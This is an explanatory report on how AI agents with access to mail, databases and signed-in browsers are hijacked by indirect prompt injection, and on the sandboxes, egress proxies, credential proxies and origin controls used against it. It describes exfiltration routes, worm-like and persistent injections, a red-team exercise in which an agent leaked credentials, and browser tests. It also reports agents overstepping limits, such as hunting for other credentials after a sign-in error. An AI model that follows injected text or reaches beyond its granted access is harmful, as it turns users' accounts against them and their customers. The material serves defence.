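# Sandboxing and permission controls for AI agents that use third-party accounts and databases

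## What an agent with access to accounts can do, and how it is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request from the model, with argument values, that software outside the model executes, such as a request to search a mailbox, open a page or change a record. Companies now connect agents to e-mail accounts, signed-in websites, databases and the programming interfaces (APIs) through which one company's software uses another's. The agent's developer usually runs none of these services, so it does not control the content the agent reads there and cannot change how those services decide whom to let in.

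Developers and their customers put two kinds of control between the agent and those services. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and network destinations an agent can reach. A permission gate is a check that a sign-in or tool call must pass before it goes ahead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Letting an agent edit customer records is hard to reconcile with that advice.

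### From the clerk's request to the changed record

Suppose a clerk at an online shop asks an agent to read the week's support e-mails and update the delivery addresses of customers who have moved. The customer database is hosted by another company. One of the e-mails contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, with instructions to send the customer list to an address outside the shop. The agent receives this paragraph as ordinary text, although the clerk would never notice it.

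The developer's program around the model, called the scaffolding, sends the clerk's one-sentence request to the model with descriptions of four tools, one each for searching the mailbox, sending mail, looking up customers and changing a customer's record. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the cycle that follows. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The scaffolding runs the operation with those arguments and sends the result back to the model together with the conversation so far. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool call.

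A model can affect the outside world only through ordinary software, where a developer can add a check that works whatever the model outputs. Where the check can go depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and web fetching, on its own servers. The developer's program normally receives the result after the operation has finished, so a check on individual calls to these tools has to run on Anthropic's side.

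The first tool call in the clerk's task is a search for messages from the past seven days. The scaffolding turns this call into a request to the mail service, which responds only if the request includes a credential, a piece of data that ties the request to an account.

One common credential is the session cookie, a small piece of data that a website sends to the browser when a person signs in. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request, and the site treats those requests as coming from that person until the cookie expires or the person signs out. An agent that works inside the clerk's own browser can therefore do whatever the clerk can do on every site where the clerk is signed in.

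An access token can grant much narrower access. An application gets one through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application to act on their account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes the token as a credential with specific access attributes, such as a scope and a lifetime. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail. A token with only that scope cannot send mail, and the clerk can withdraw it without changing the password.

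OAuth tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). The mail service checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the request, but it does not check why the request was made.

The mail service returns the week's messages, and the scaffolding passes their text to the model. One customer has moved, so the model outputs a call to change that customer's record, with the new street and postcode as arguments. The scaffolding attaches the database credential. The database service checks the credential and overwrites the old address, so the next parcel goes to the new house. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, covers only agents that can make persistent changes outside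 themselves, as this one can.

### Why text in an e-mail can take over the agent

The e-mail with the hidden paragraph reaches the model the same way as the legitimate ones. The model's input is a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the clerk's sentence, the tool descriptions and the text of every message. (These tokens are short fragments of text, not access tokens.) The model predicts each token from the ones before it. A developer can label the e-mails as e-mails, but the label is more text in the same sequence, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

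Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of what this means for applications. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the chat box. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can place text where a model will retrieve it can attack somebody else's session. They named the method indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in content the agent reads, such as a web page or e-mail, which it mistakes for its user's. Hijacking is the result of a successful injection, when the agent pursues the attacker's goal with the user's access. (NIST uses "agent hijacking" as a name for the attack itself.)

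Their test application had tools much like the clerk's. It could read and send e-mail, look up an address book, fetch web pages and keep notes. In one demonstration, an incoming message instructed the model to forward it to the contacts in the address book, which spread the injection from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm. The application ran on prepared content and could not contact real systems. The group also attacked Bing Chat, a live Microsoft product, with instructions in the invisible comments of a web page that the user had open. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known type of forbidden prompt, but it followed such prompts when they were in a web page.

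An attacker also does not need to know much about the victim's set-up. Greshake and colleagues found that a prompt stating only a goal could be enough, and that the model worked out the steps. The hidden paragraph in the clerk's mailbox does not have to name the database or the tool that reads it. These demonstrations used models from early 2023 and do not show how often an attack succeeds. Researchers measure that with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

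*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that comparing the two attacks misleads people and that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and a carelessly written site passes them to its database, which executes them. Web developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database never treats a value as a command. David C argues that this fix isn't available for a language model, because it has no separate channel for the values. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark the e-mail text as data or run a detector over it. In his view, these measures all try to add a distinction between instructions and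 data that the underlying technology doesn't have.

David C's view is a judgement about how current models work, and he qualifies it with "may". Anthropic reports that training and other safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. Still, a developer who accepts his view and limits what a hijacked agent could do loses fairly little if the view is wrong, while one who relies on the model to resist hijacking has no other protection when it fails.

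### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf, is older than language models. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short note about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write in the compiler's directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost its billing information.

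Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own directory permission and the user's, with no way to specify which it meant to use for each file. No single part of the compiler was wrong. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between their two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

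Like the compiler, the clerk's agent can be misused by someone with less access than it has. It holds credentials for the mailbox and the database, which whoever wrote the hidden paragraph lacks. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could rewrite its compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each file, but a model has no reliable record of whose words led to a given tool call. He writes that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything they could do with direct access to the same tools.

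If the injection works, the agent looks up customers through its usual tool and then sends a message. The services accept both requests because each comes with a valid token whose scope covers the action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that an investigator would see a successful, authorised API call in the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a similar hypothetical scenario, in which an attacker who controls a minor tool uses a procurement agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs appear legitimate.

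David C is more hopeful about logs. He recommends that operators record the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the database company's log would contain nothing odd, but a record of everything the model received would contain the white paragraph, though someone would have to think to search for it.

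He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the rule is applied strictly, an agent that reads strangers' mail gets no privileged tools and can't do the clerk's task at all. Under a looser version, a customer's e-mail could justify a change to that customer's own address and nothing else. To enforce this, software outside the model would have to establish who sent the e-mail and which record belongs to them.

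### Attack, mistake and overreach

An agent can damage the customer database even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature of the company's programming agent, distinguishes honest mistakes from "overeager" behaviour.

In an honest mistake, the agent gets a fact wrong. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy and delete it. In one case in Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The clerk's agent could likewise pick the wrong customer if two were called J. Martin.

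An agent that oversteps understands the task but goes further than its user would allow in order to finish it. Another agent in Anthropic's log hit a sign-in error and began to search configuration files for other credentials that might work. In the clerk's office, the agent might be unable to update a locked account in the database, find an administrator's password in an old e-mail and use it. The Australian guidance describes an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. Anthropic lists a model that pursues a goal of its own as a separate category, although the requests it sends to the database may look much like those of an agent that oversteps.

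An outside attacker can also trick the user into giving the agent malicious instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic e-mailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step was for the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. Comparing each action with the user's request does little to prevent this attack, because the malicious instructions are part of that request.

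The distinction determines which controls are worth having. A filter for injected instructions does not help in the case of the two J. Martins, because neither customer wrote anything hostile. Limits on what the agent can access apply in every case. Anthropic points out that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

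### What persistent internet access adds

So far the clerk's agent has read one batch of mail. If the shop leaves it running with an open internet connection, each new message and each page it fetches gives an attacker another opportunity. An attacker who fails can change the wording and try again with little effort.

A successful injection can also outlast the session. Greshake and colleagues had a hijacked model write part of the injection into its stored notes, then reset the model. It behaved normally until a user asked it to consult the notes, and the instructions took effect again. In a related demonstration, the model fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, which gave the attacker close to remote control. A company can inspect a connected tool that runs on its own machine and pin its version, but Anthropic points out that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour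 after the company has approved it. A tool that works as intended can still deliver malicious text, since a connector to a code repository will load whatever a stranger has written in the repository's description.

Data can also leave through the connection. The agent can send it by e-mail, but it can also leak data through tools that only read. To fetch a web page, the agent's computer sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and that address can contain a customer's name and street. Greshake and colleagues sent data out in search queries and web addresses. An egress control, which restricts where data can go from the sandbox, can block the route to the attacker's server. It is less effective against e-mail, because the agent needs the mail service for its legitimate work and the service delivers to anyone.

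To steal the customer list, the attacker needs an agent that reads the hostile e-mail, can read the list and has a way to send data out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. Corrupting the records requires less, because an attacker who wants other people's parcels delivered to his own house doesn't need the agent to send anything out. He needs only the tool that changes addresses.

### Where a control can sit

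David C advises developers to put most of their effort into safeguards that constrain what the system can do and don't depend on a language model. Most places to put these safeguards are outside the model, and the clerk's task passes through them roughly in the order below.

| Point on the path | Control | Effect in the clerk's task |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in to the mailbox and database | A permission gate that shows the user which scopes the agent would receive | The clerk can refuse the scope for sending mail |
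| The agent's computer and network | A sandbox with egress control, often through an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused) | A request to the attacker's web address fails |
| The signed-in browser | Separation by origin (the scheme, host and port of a web address, the unit by which browsers keep sites apart) | An agent confined to the mail site cannot open the clerk's other accounts |
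| Text on its way into the model | A detector for injected instructions, and training to disregard them | The agent may ignore the white paragraph, with no guarantee |
| The credential | Narrow scopes and a short lifetime | A token for reading mail cannot send the customer list |
| The tool call, before it runs | An approval prompt (a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action), an action classifier (a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person) or a fixed rule in code | The clerk, the classifier or the rule can stop a message to an unknown recipient |
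| The database | The database's own permissions, limits on each change and a means of undoing it | An export of the whole list fails, and staff can restore an overwritten address |

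## Isolating the agent's computer and its network connections

The clerk's agent has four tools so far, and its developer wrote all of them. Many agents also have a tool that runs commands on a computer. The shop might add one so the agent can convert a spreadsheet of new addresses that a business customer e-mailed. A hijacked agent with this tool could run any program on the machine, read any file the clerk can read and connect to any server on the internet.

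A sandbox limits these powers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits on the files, network connections and environment variables that an agent's tools can access. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords. The tools should have no credentials unless someone has explicitly granted them.

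### Which kernel the agent's programs use

Every program opens files and network connections by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The main isolation methods differ in which kernel handles those calls and how much of that kernel the agent's programs can reach.

The lightest method runs the agent's programs on the ordinary computer and has the kernel block some of their requests. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS work this way. There is no second system to install or start, so this adds little overhead. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for a Linux sandbox of this type, has a target start-up time of under 10 milliseconds. But the agent's programs still share a kernel with everything else on the machine, and an attacker who finds a bug in it may be able to escape the sandbox.

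A container gives a program its own view of the files, the running processes and the network. Containers are a common way to run software on servers, but they share the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents on server clusters, notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let a program escape its container. Containers also take some preparation, which *Sandlock* considers excessive for a command that runs for 50 milliseconds.

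gVisor adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. It handles most system calls itself, so malicious code would have to break gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some software-building tools depend on details of the real kernel that gVisor may not reproduce.

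A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and processor features keep it apart from the host, so a bug in that kernel doesn't directly compromise the host. Firecracker, a stripped-down type of virtual machine, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, according to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, uses Firecracker because it is the most strongly isolated option that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, since their security depends on the hypervisor (the software that runs them) and on the code that imitates hardware such as disks.

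Anthropic has used several of these methods in its own products. Its chat website, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers, and Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions. Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work such as the clerk's, runs code in a virtual machine. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can judge whether a command deserves an exception, while an office worker often can't, so Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement.

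The virtual machine caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop back to the host and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't observe activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

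*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. In the shop, a hijacked session on Monday could leave behind a file that misleads the agent on Tuesday, even after someone has deleted the original e-mail.

### Limits that a program can ignore

Even strong isolation of the agent's computer does not by itself restrict what the agent sends over the network or which passwords it can read. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, therefore scores a sandbox's strength from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers: isolation of the computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging.

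| Strength | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | Programs connect to any server |
| 1 | The program can ignore the limit | A setting directs programs to a filter, but another route stays open |
| 2 | Software that the program can't bypass enforces the limit, though an operator could reconfigure it | A filter outside the sandbox is the only approved exit |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and the program can't undo it | The kernel refuses every connection except the one to the filter |
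| 4 | The resource is absent | The virtual machine has no network device |

A limit of strength 1 can look like a real one in ordinary use. Developers often send an agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on another program's behalf, by setting an environment variable. Most common tools use this setting, but according to Anthropic's deployment guide, the built-in fetch function of Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. A program that uses fetch will therefore bypass the proxy if the computer has another route to the internet, even without an attack, and will fail to connect if it doesn't.

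E2B, a cloud service that provides sandboxes for agents, scores 4 for isolation of the computer because it uses Firecracker, but 2 for the network and 1 for credentials, which it stores in environment variables that the agent can read. The taxonomy's author thinks the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and says it gives a false sense of security. A hijacked agent in such a machine couldn't touch the clerk's own files, but it could read the database credential and send it to the attacker.

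Under the taxonomy, a sandbox addresses data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains this rule and welcomes the scale as a testable definition of "sandboxed". E2B falls short because its credential layer scores below 2. The taxonomy's author suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. E2B passes when combined with Warden, which supplies the credential controls.

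The method assumes that both products cover everything the agent does. A credential proxy that handles only half of the agent's programs would leave the other half exposed, regardless of the combined score. The scores are also provisional, because the taxonomy's first version is still awaiting community review and TechRadar notes that nearly all of its product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests.

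### The route of one network request

Egress control works best when the sandbox starts with no network. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a container with its network switched off, so direct connections and name lookups fail. A Firecracker virtual machine can likewise run without an external network interface. The developer then opens one channel from the sandbox to a proxy on the host. The proxy must run outside the sandbox because a hijacked agent could otherwise stop it or rewrite its rules.

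When a program in the sandbox needs to contact the mail service, it sends the service's host name to the proxy, which looks for that name on its allowlist. In Claude Code, this list starts empty. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox, the first request for a new host produces an approval prompt in the ordinary interactive mode. Administrators can have these requests refused without a prompt.

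Some products instead allow traffic by default. Docker's *Network policies* describes an experimental sandbox with a filtering proxy that permits all web traffic except to private and local addresses, so a request to the attacker's public server would go through. Docker calls this permissive setting "allowlist mode" and the strict one "denylist mode", the reverse of the usual meaning, so an administrator who chooses by name could pick the wrong one.

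Once the mail service's name has passed the check, the proxy looks up its numeric network address. The proxy has to do this outside the sandbox because a name lookup can carry data. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that handles its lookups and read anything an agent puts into the name. AgentWiki's *Agent Sandbox Security* lists this among the ways data can leave. If only the proxy can perform lookups, and only for permitted names, the attacker's server never receives a lookup from the agent.

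The proxy should also check the address that a permitted name resolves to, because it might belong to the host machine or to the internal service that gives programs on a cloud server information about that server. Claude Code's proxy refuses a connection if the name resolves only to such local addresses. Docker's proxy makes a similar check but, to save time, skips it for hosts that the administrator has explicitly allowed.

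Most traffic to the mail service is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read the name of the host a program asked for but not the request. Claude Code's proxy works this way by default and relies on the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different host. A stricter proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. The sandbox must be set up to trust that proxy's certificate, and programs that accept only one particular certificate stop working.

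Decrypting the traffic makes finer rules possible. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a third-party guide to OpenAI's programming agent, describes a mode that allows only the types of web request meant for reading and blocks those that send or delete data. If the clerk's mail service uses one host for both reading and sending, a rule like this could let the agent read mail but not send it. The database would need a separate rule, since the agent has to change records there. Data could still get out under the read-only rule, because a request to read a page can carry data in its address.

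### Credentials that the model never holds

The proxy can also hold the agent's credentials. A program in the sandbox sends a request containing a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real access token before forwarding the request, so the token never enters the sandbox.

*Tracekit Box* uses a proxy that adds the real token only to requests for exact hosts, and only in one header, the labelled field where the service expects it. In the traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the token or its placeholder anywhere else. It also removes the token from responses in case the service repeats it.

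Claude Code offers a similar option, which requires a proxy that decrypts traffic. If the user forgets to turn decryption on, the service receives the placeholder instead of the token, so the sign-in fails but the token stays secret.

A hijacked agent can still use the account through the proxy, which attaches the real token to malicious and legitimate requests alike, but the attacker can't copy the token and use it later from his own computer. A proxy written for one service can check requests more closely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for code repositories in the cloud version of Claude Code. Before attaching the real credential, the proxy checks details such as whether the agent is sending changes only to the configured branch, a separate line of work within the repository.

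Most database drivers, the software that opens a direct connection to a database, ignore proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even when the database is on the allowlist. If a script needs the database, Anthropic's documentation suggests running it outside the sandbox, with an approval prompt each time. The script then has the user's full access, and the agent can edit it before it runs if it is in the project folder.

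Anthropic's deployment guide describes a narrower alternative, a custom tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. The clerk's tool for changing a customer's record can work this way. The agent supplies a name and an address but cannot run other code with the database credential.

### Why files and network need limits together

*Beyond permission prompts* introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Commands can change files only in the project folder and in exceptions such as a temporary folder. They can reach the internet only through the proxy. The same limits apply to every script or program that a command starts.

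Limits on file access and network access are each weak without the other. If only file access were limited, a hijacked agent could still read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other servers, and send them to an attacker. An agent with unrestricted file access could alter a program or start-up file that the computer later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. The current version also blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files, even those in the project folder, because an agent that could edit them might add a program for Claude Code to start outside the sandbox.

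The file limits mostly restrict writing. A command in the sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user blocks access to them. If the user doesn't, the network limits must stop the credentials from being sent out. The model itself may do little to protect them. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, an employee ran a malicious prompt, and across 25 runs Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can defend against this, through egress control that blocks the upload and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

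The sandbox also reduces interruptions, because commands that stay within its limits can run without approval. Claude Code prompts the user mainly when a command needs access to something outside those limits. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports that this cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure prevented harm, but fewer prompts could plausibly improve safety, since people may read each one more carefully.

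These limits have several exceptions:

- The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't run on native Windows.
- If a missing component stops the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting tells it to exit.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user's settings determine whether a person, a classifier or an existing rule approves the retry, and an administrator can turn retries off.
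- The sandbox covers only commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool and the local programs that connect it to other services run outside.

The last exception matters most to the shop because the sandbox's allowlist wouldn't apply to its mail and database connections if they were programs of this type. To put them within one boundary, the developer would have to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate copy of the sandbox software.

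### Agents that need the open web

A short allowlist suits an agent that uses one mail service and one database, but not one that researches questions on the open web, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. OpenAI has built two controls for this situation.

One safeguard is to check the links an agent opens, since a web address can carry private data out. An agent might leak data this way while loading an image or previewing a link, without the user noticing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that begins on a trusted site can end on the attacker's server. Strict lists also produce frequent false alarms, and people learn to click through them.

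OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It runs a crawler, a program that records public pages as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the system looks for it in the crawler's index. An address in the index was already public independently of the user's conversation, so it is much less likely to contain the user's data. If the hidden paragraph causes the clerk's agent to add a customer's name and street to the attacker's address, the result is a new address that is unlikely to be in the index. When an address is missing from the index, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

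The warning can show the user the information that the link would transmit. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. For websites that opt out of being catalogued by OpenAI, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page that passes may still contain false statements or malicious instructions. The agent could also reveal a little information through its choice of which public pages to open, although sending something as large as a customer list this way would be slow.

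The other control, Lockdown Mode, is an optional setting that removes most live connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for a small set of users with high security needs, such as executives at prominent organisations. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already cached, so that no live request carries data outside OpenAI's network. The results can be out of date or missing. ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web or download files, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, its editing workspace. Deep Research is unavailable, as is agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.

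According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, a cached page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that could make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and personal users can switch the setting off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent data theft, and it lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

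Lockdown Mode's effect on connected apps depends on the account. On personal and small-business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when they conflict with its protections, so the clerk's task would probably fail. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions stay available. They could permit the task, but they would have to decide whether each action gives an attacker a way to receive data.

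Under OpenAI's guidance, the risk of an action depends on who can see its result. OpenAI rates reading through a trusted app as lower risk than writing, and advises against any write action whose effects a malicious actor might be able to see. Letting the agent email any address is plainly unsafe by this test. Changing a customer's record can also be unsafe, though less obviously. If customers can sign in and view their own details, an attacker who is also a customer could have the agent copy other people's addresses into his record and read them there.

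### A permitted service as the way out

In Claude Cowork, an attacker could steal files through a permitted destination. The product needs access to Anthropic's API, so its allowlist included the API's host. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed those instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the host was on the allowlist.

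Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now recommends treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that host. To fix Cowork, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the credential issued to that session, so an upload with the attacker's credential now fails. Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's software.

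This fix wouldn't help the clerk, because the agent needs the mail service on the allowlist to read the week's messages. If the agent can also send mail, it can send out a message containing the customer list, since the request goes to a permitted host with the clerk's valid token. The mail service then delivers the message from its own servers, which the shop's proxy doesn't control.

The same sandbox could satisfy the taxonomy's rule on data theft, with high scores for files, network and credentials, because the scores measure how firmly each limit holds and every limit holds here. To stop the message, the shop would have to issue a token that can't send mail or check the recipient before the call runs. The proxy could check the recipient only if it decrypted the request and had a rule for this mail service.

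Sandboxes also have bugs. Researchers have found flaws in several that companies had already shipped, and Anthropic reports that the failures in its own products occurred in parts it had built itself, while the standard components worked. A developer can reduce this risk by using mature components and updating them promptly. But even without bugs, sandboxing offers no protection against abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its work, as the security company Sophos notes.

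The isolation boundary surrounds the agent's computer, while the customer records are stored on someone else's. The shop can delete the virtual machine when the session ends, but this won't restore any addresses that a hijacked agent has overwritten in the database.

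## Keeping websites apart when an agent uses a signed-in browser

The shop's mail service and customer database both have websites, so the clerk could let an agent work in the browser instead of giving it special tools. An agentic browser has a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The agent can use every site where the clerk is signed in, including the clerk's bank.

### What the same-origin policy prevents

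Suppose the clerk has the bank's site open in one tab and a hostile page in another. Most pages contain scripts, which are small programs that run in the browser, and a script on the hostile page might try to read the clerk's balance from the bank's page. The browser compares the two pages' origins and refuses access because they differ. This rule, called the same-origin policy, dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. It is a large part of why people can visit an unfamiliar site without first signing out of their bank.

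Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that the two origins must match exactly. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a site count as different origins, and so do its host names with and without "www".

The policy also covers frames, which are areas of a page that display another page. If the hostile page loads the bank's site in a frame, the two appear together on the screen, but neither can read the other's content unless the other explicitly allows it.

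Users can move data between websites in ways that scripts can't. If the clerk copies the balance and pastes it into the hostile page, the browser treats this as the clerk's decision.

To the browser, an agent's reading and typing look like a human user's. When the agent reads a bank's page, the text becomes part of the model's input, and the agent can later type it into another site's page. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed from one origin to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

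The security company Trail of Bits exploited the lack of isolation in several agentic browsers, which it doesn't name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one attack described in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, planted text told the agent to open a service where the user was signed in, find the user's name in the welcome message, and open a web address containing that name. The attack worked because the browsers reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests.

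Another attack used a sign-in link to the attacker's own account, like those some services e-mail to people in place of a password. When the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account. A user who didn't notice could then type customers' details into the attacker's database.

### Tests of seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built a simple page with text saying that a person called Alice likes cats, and put a frame from a different origin inside it with text saying that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They used similar pages to test whether agents read other tabs and typed into text fields.

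| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its auto browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
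| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "no" can mean that the browser prevents the action or that the model declined it. The difference matters because a better-worded injection may overcome a model's refusal. In Firefox the browser clearly sets the limit, because its page-summary button sends the model a fixed prompt with the text of the outer page and no mention of any frame. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included a frame's text in early trials but later stopped, which suggests that the limit there may depend on the model.

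Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read passwords that appear on the screen as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts inside any page or frame. It is a browser extension with permission to access every site, whereas the browser vendors built the other agents into their products.

The researchers demonstrated a data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from another origin, a form that submitted itself, and an instruction to include the frame in any summary and enter the summary into the form. The agent did so, and the form sent the frame's text to a server that simulated the attacker's. The attack also worked in reverse, with a hostile frame stealing text from the page around it.

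A hostile frame inside a trusted page is probably a greater danger in practice than a hostile page that frames a trusted site. Many sites block other sites from framing them, or don't receive the user's cookies when framed, so a hostile page can seldom display the user's signed-in account. But an advertisement on a webmail page may be in a frame beside the user's messages.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also met the conditions for this theft, because they read the frame and could type into the page. However, their models refused to follow the simple instructions the researchers placed on a test page.

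Agents can also mix up information from different sites through their memory of past chats. Near the end of the tests, Comet's answer to a question about Alice included animals from several earlier pages. A hostile page could use this to plant a false fact, such as a wrong telephone number for the user's bank, without giving the agent any instructions.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft (which paid for part of the research) sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. According to the paper, Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't replied, but the university's news article says Perplexity also declined the report.

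OpenAI's objection has some merit, because the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection and the researchers had no working injection for the other three browsers. But the researchers wanted to know what still separates two websites after an injection succeeds, and a model's refusal of one crude instruction doesn't answer that question.

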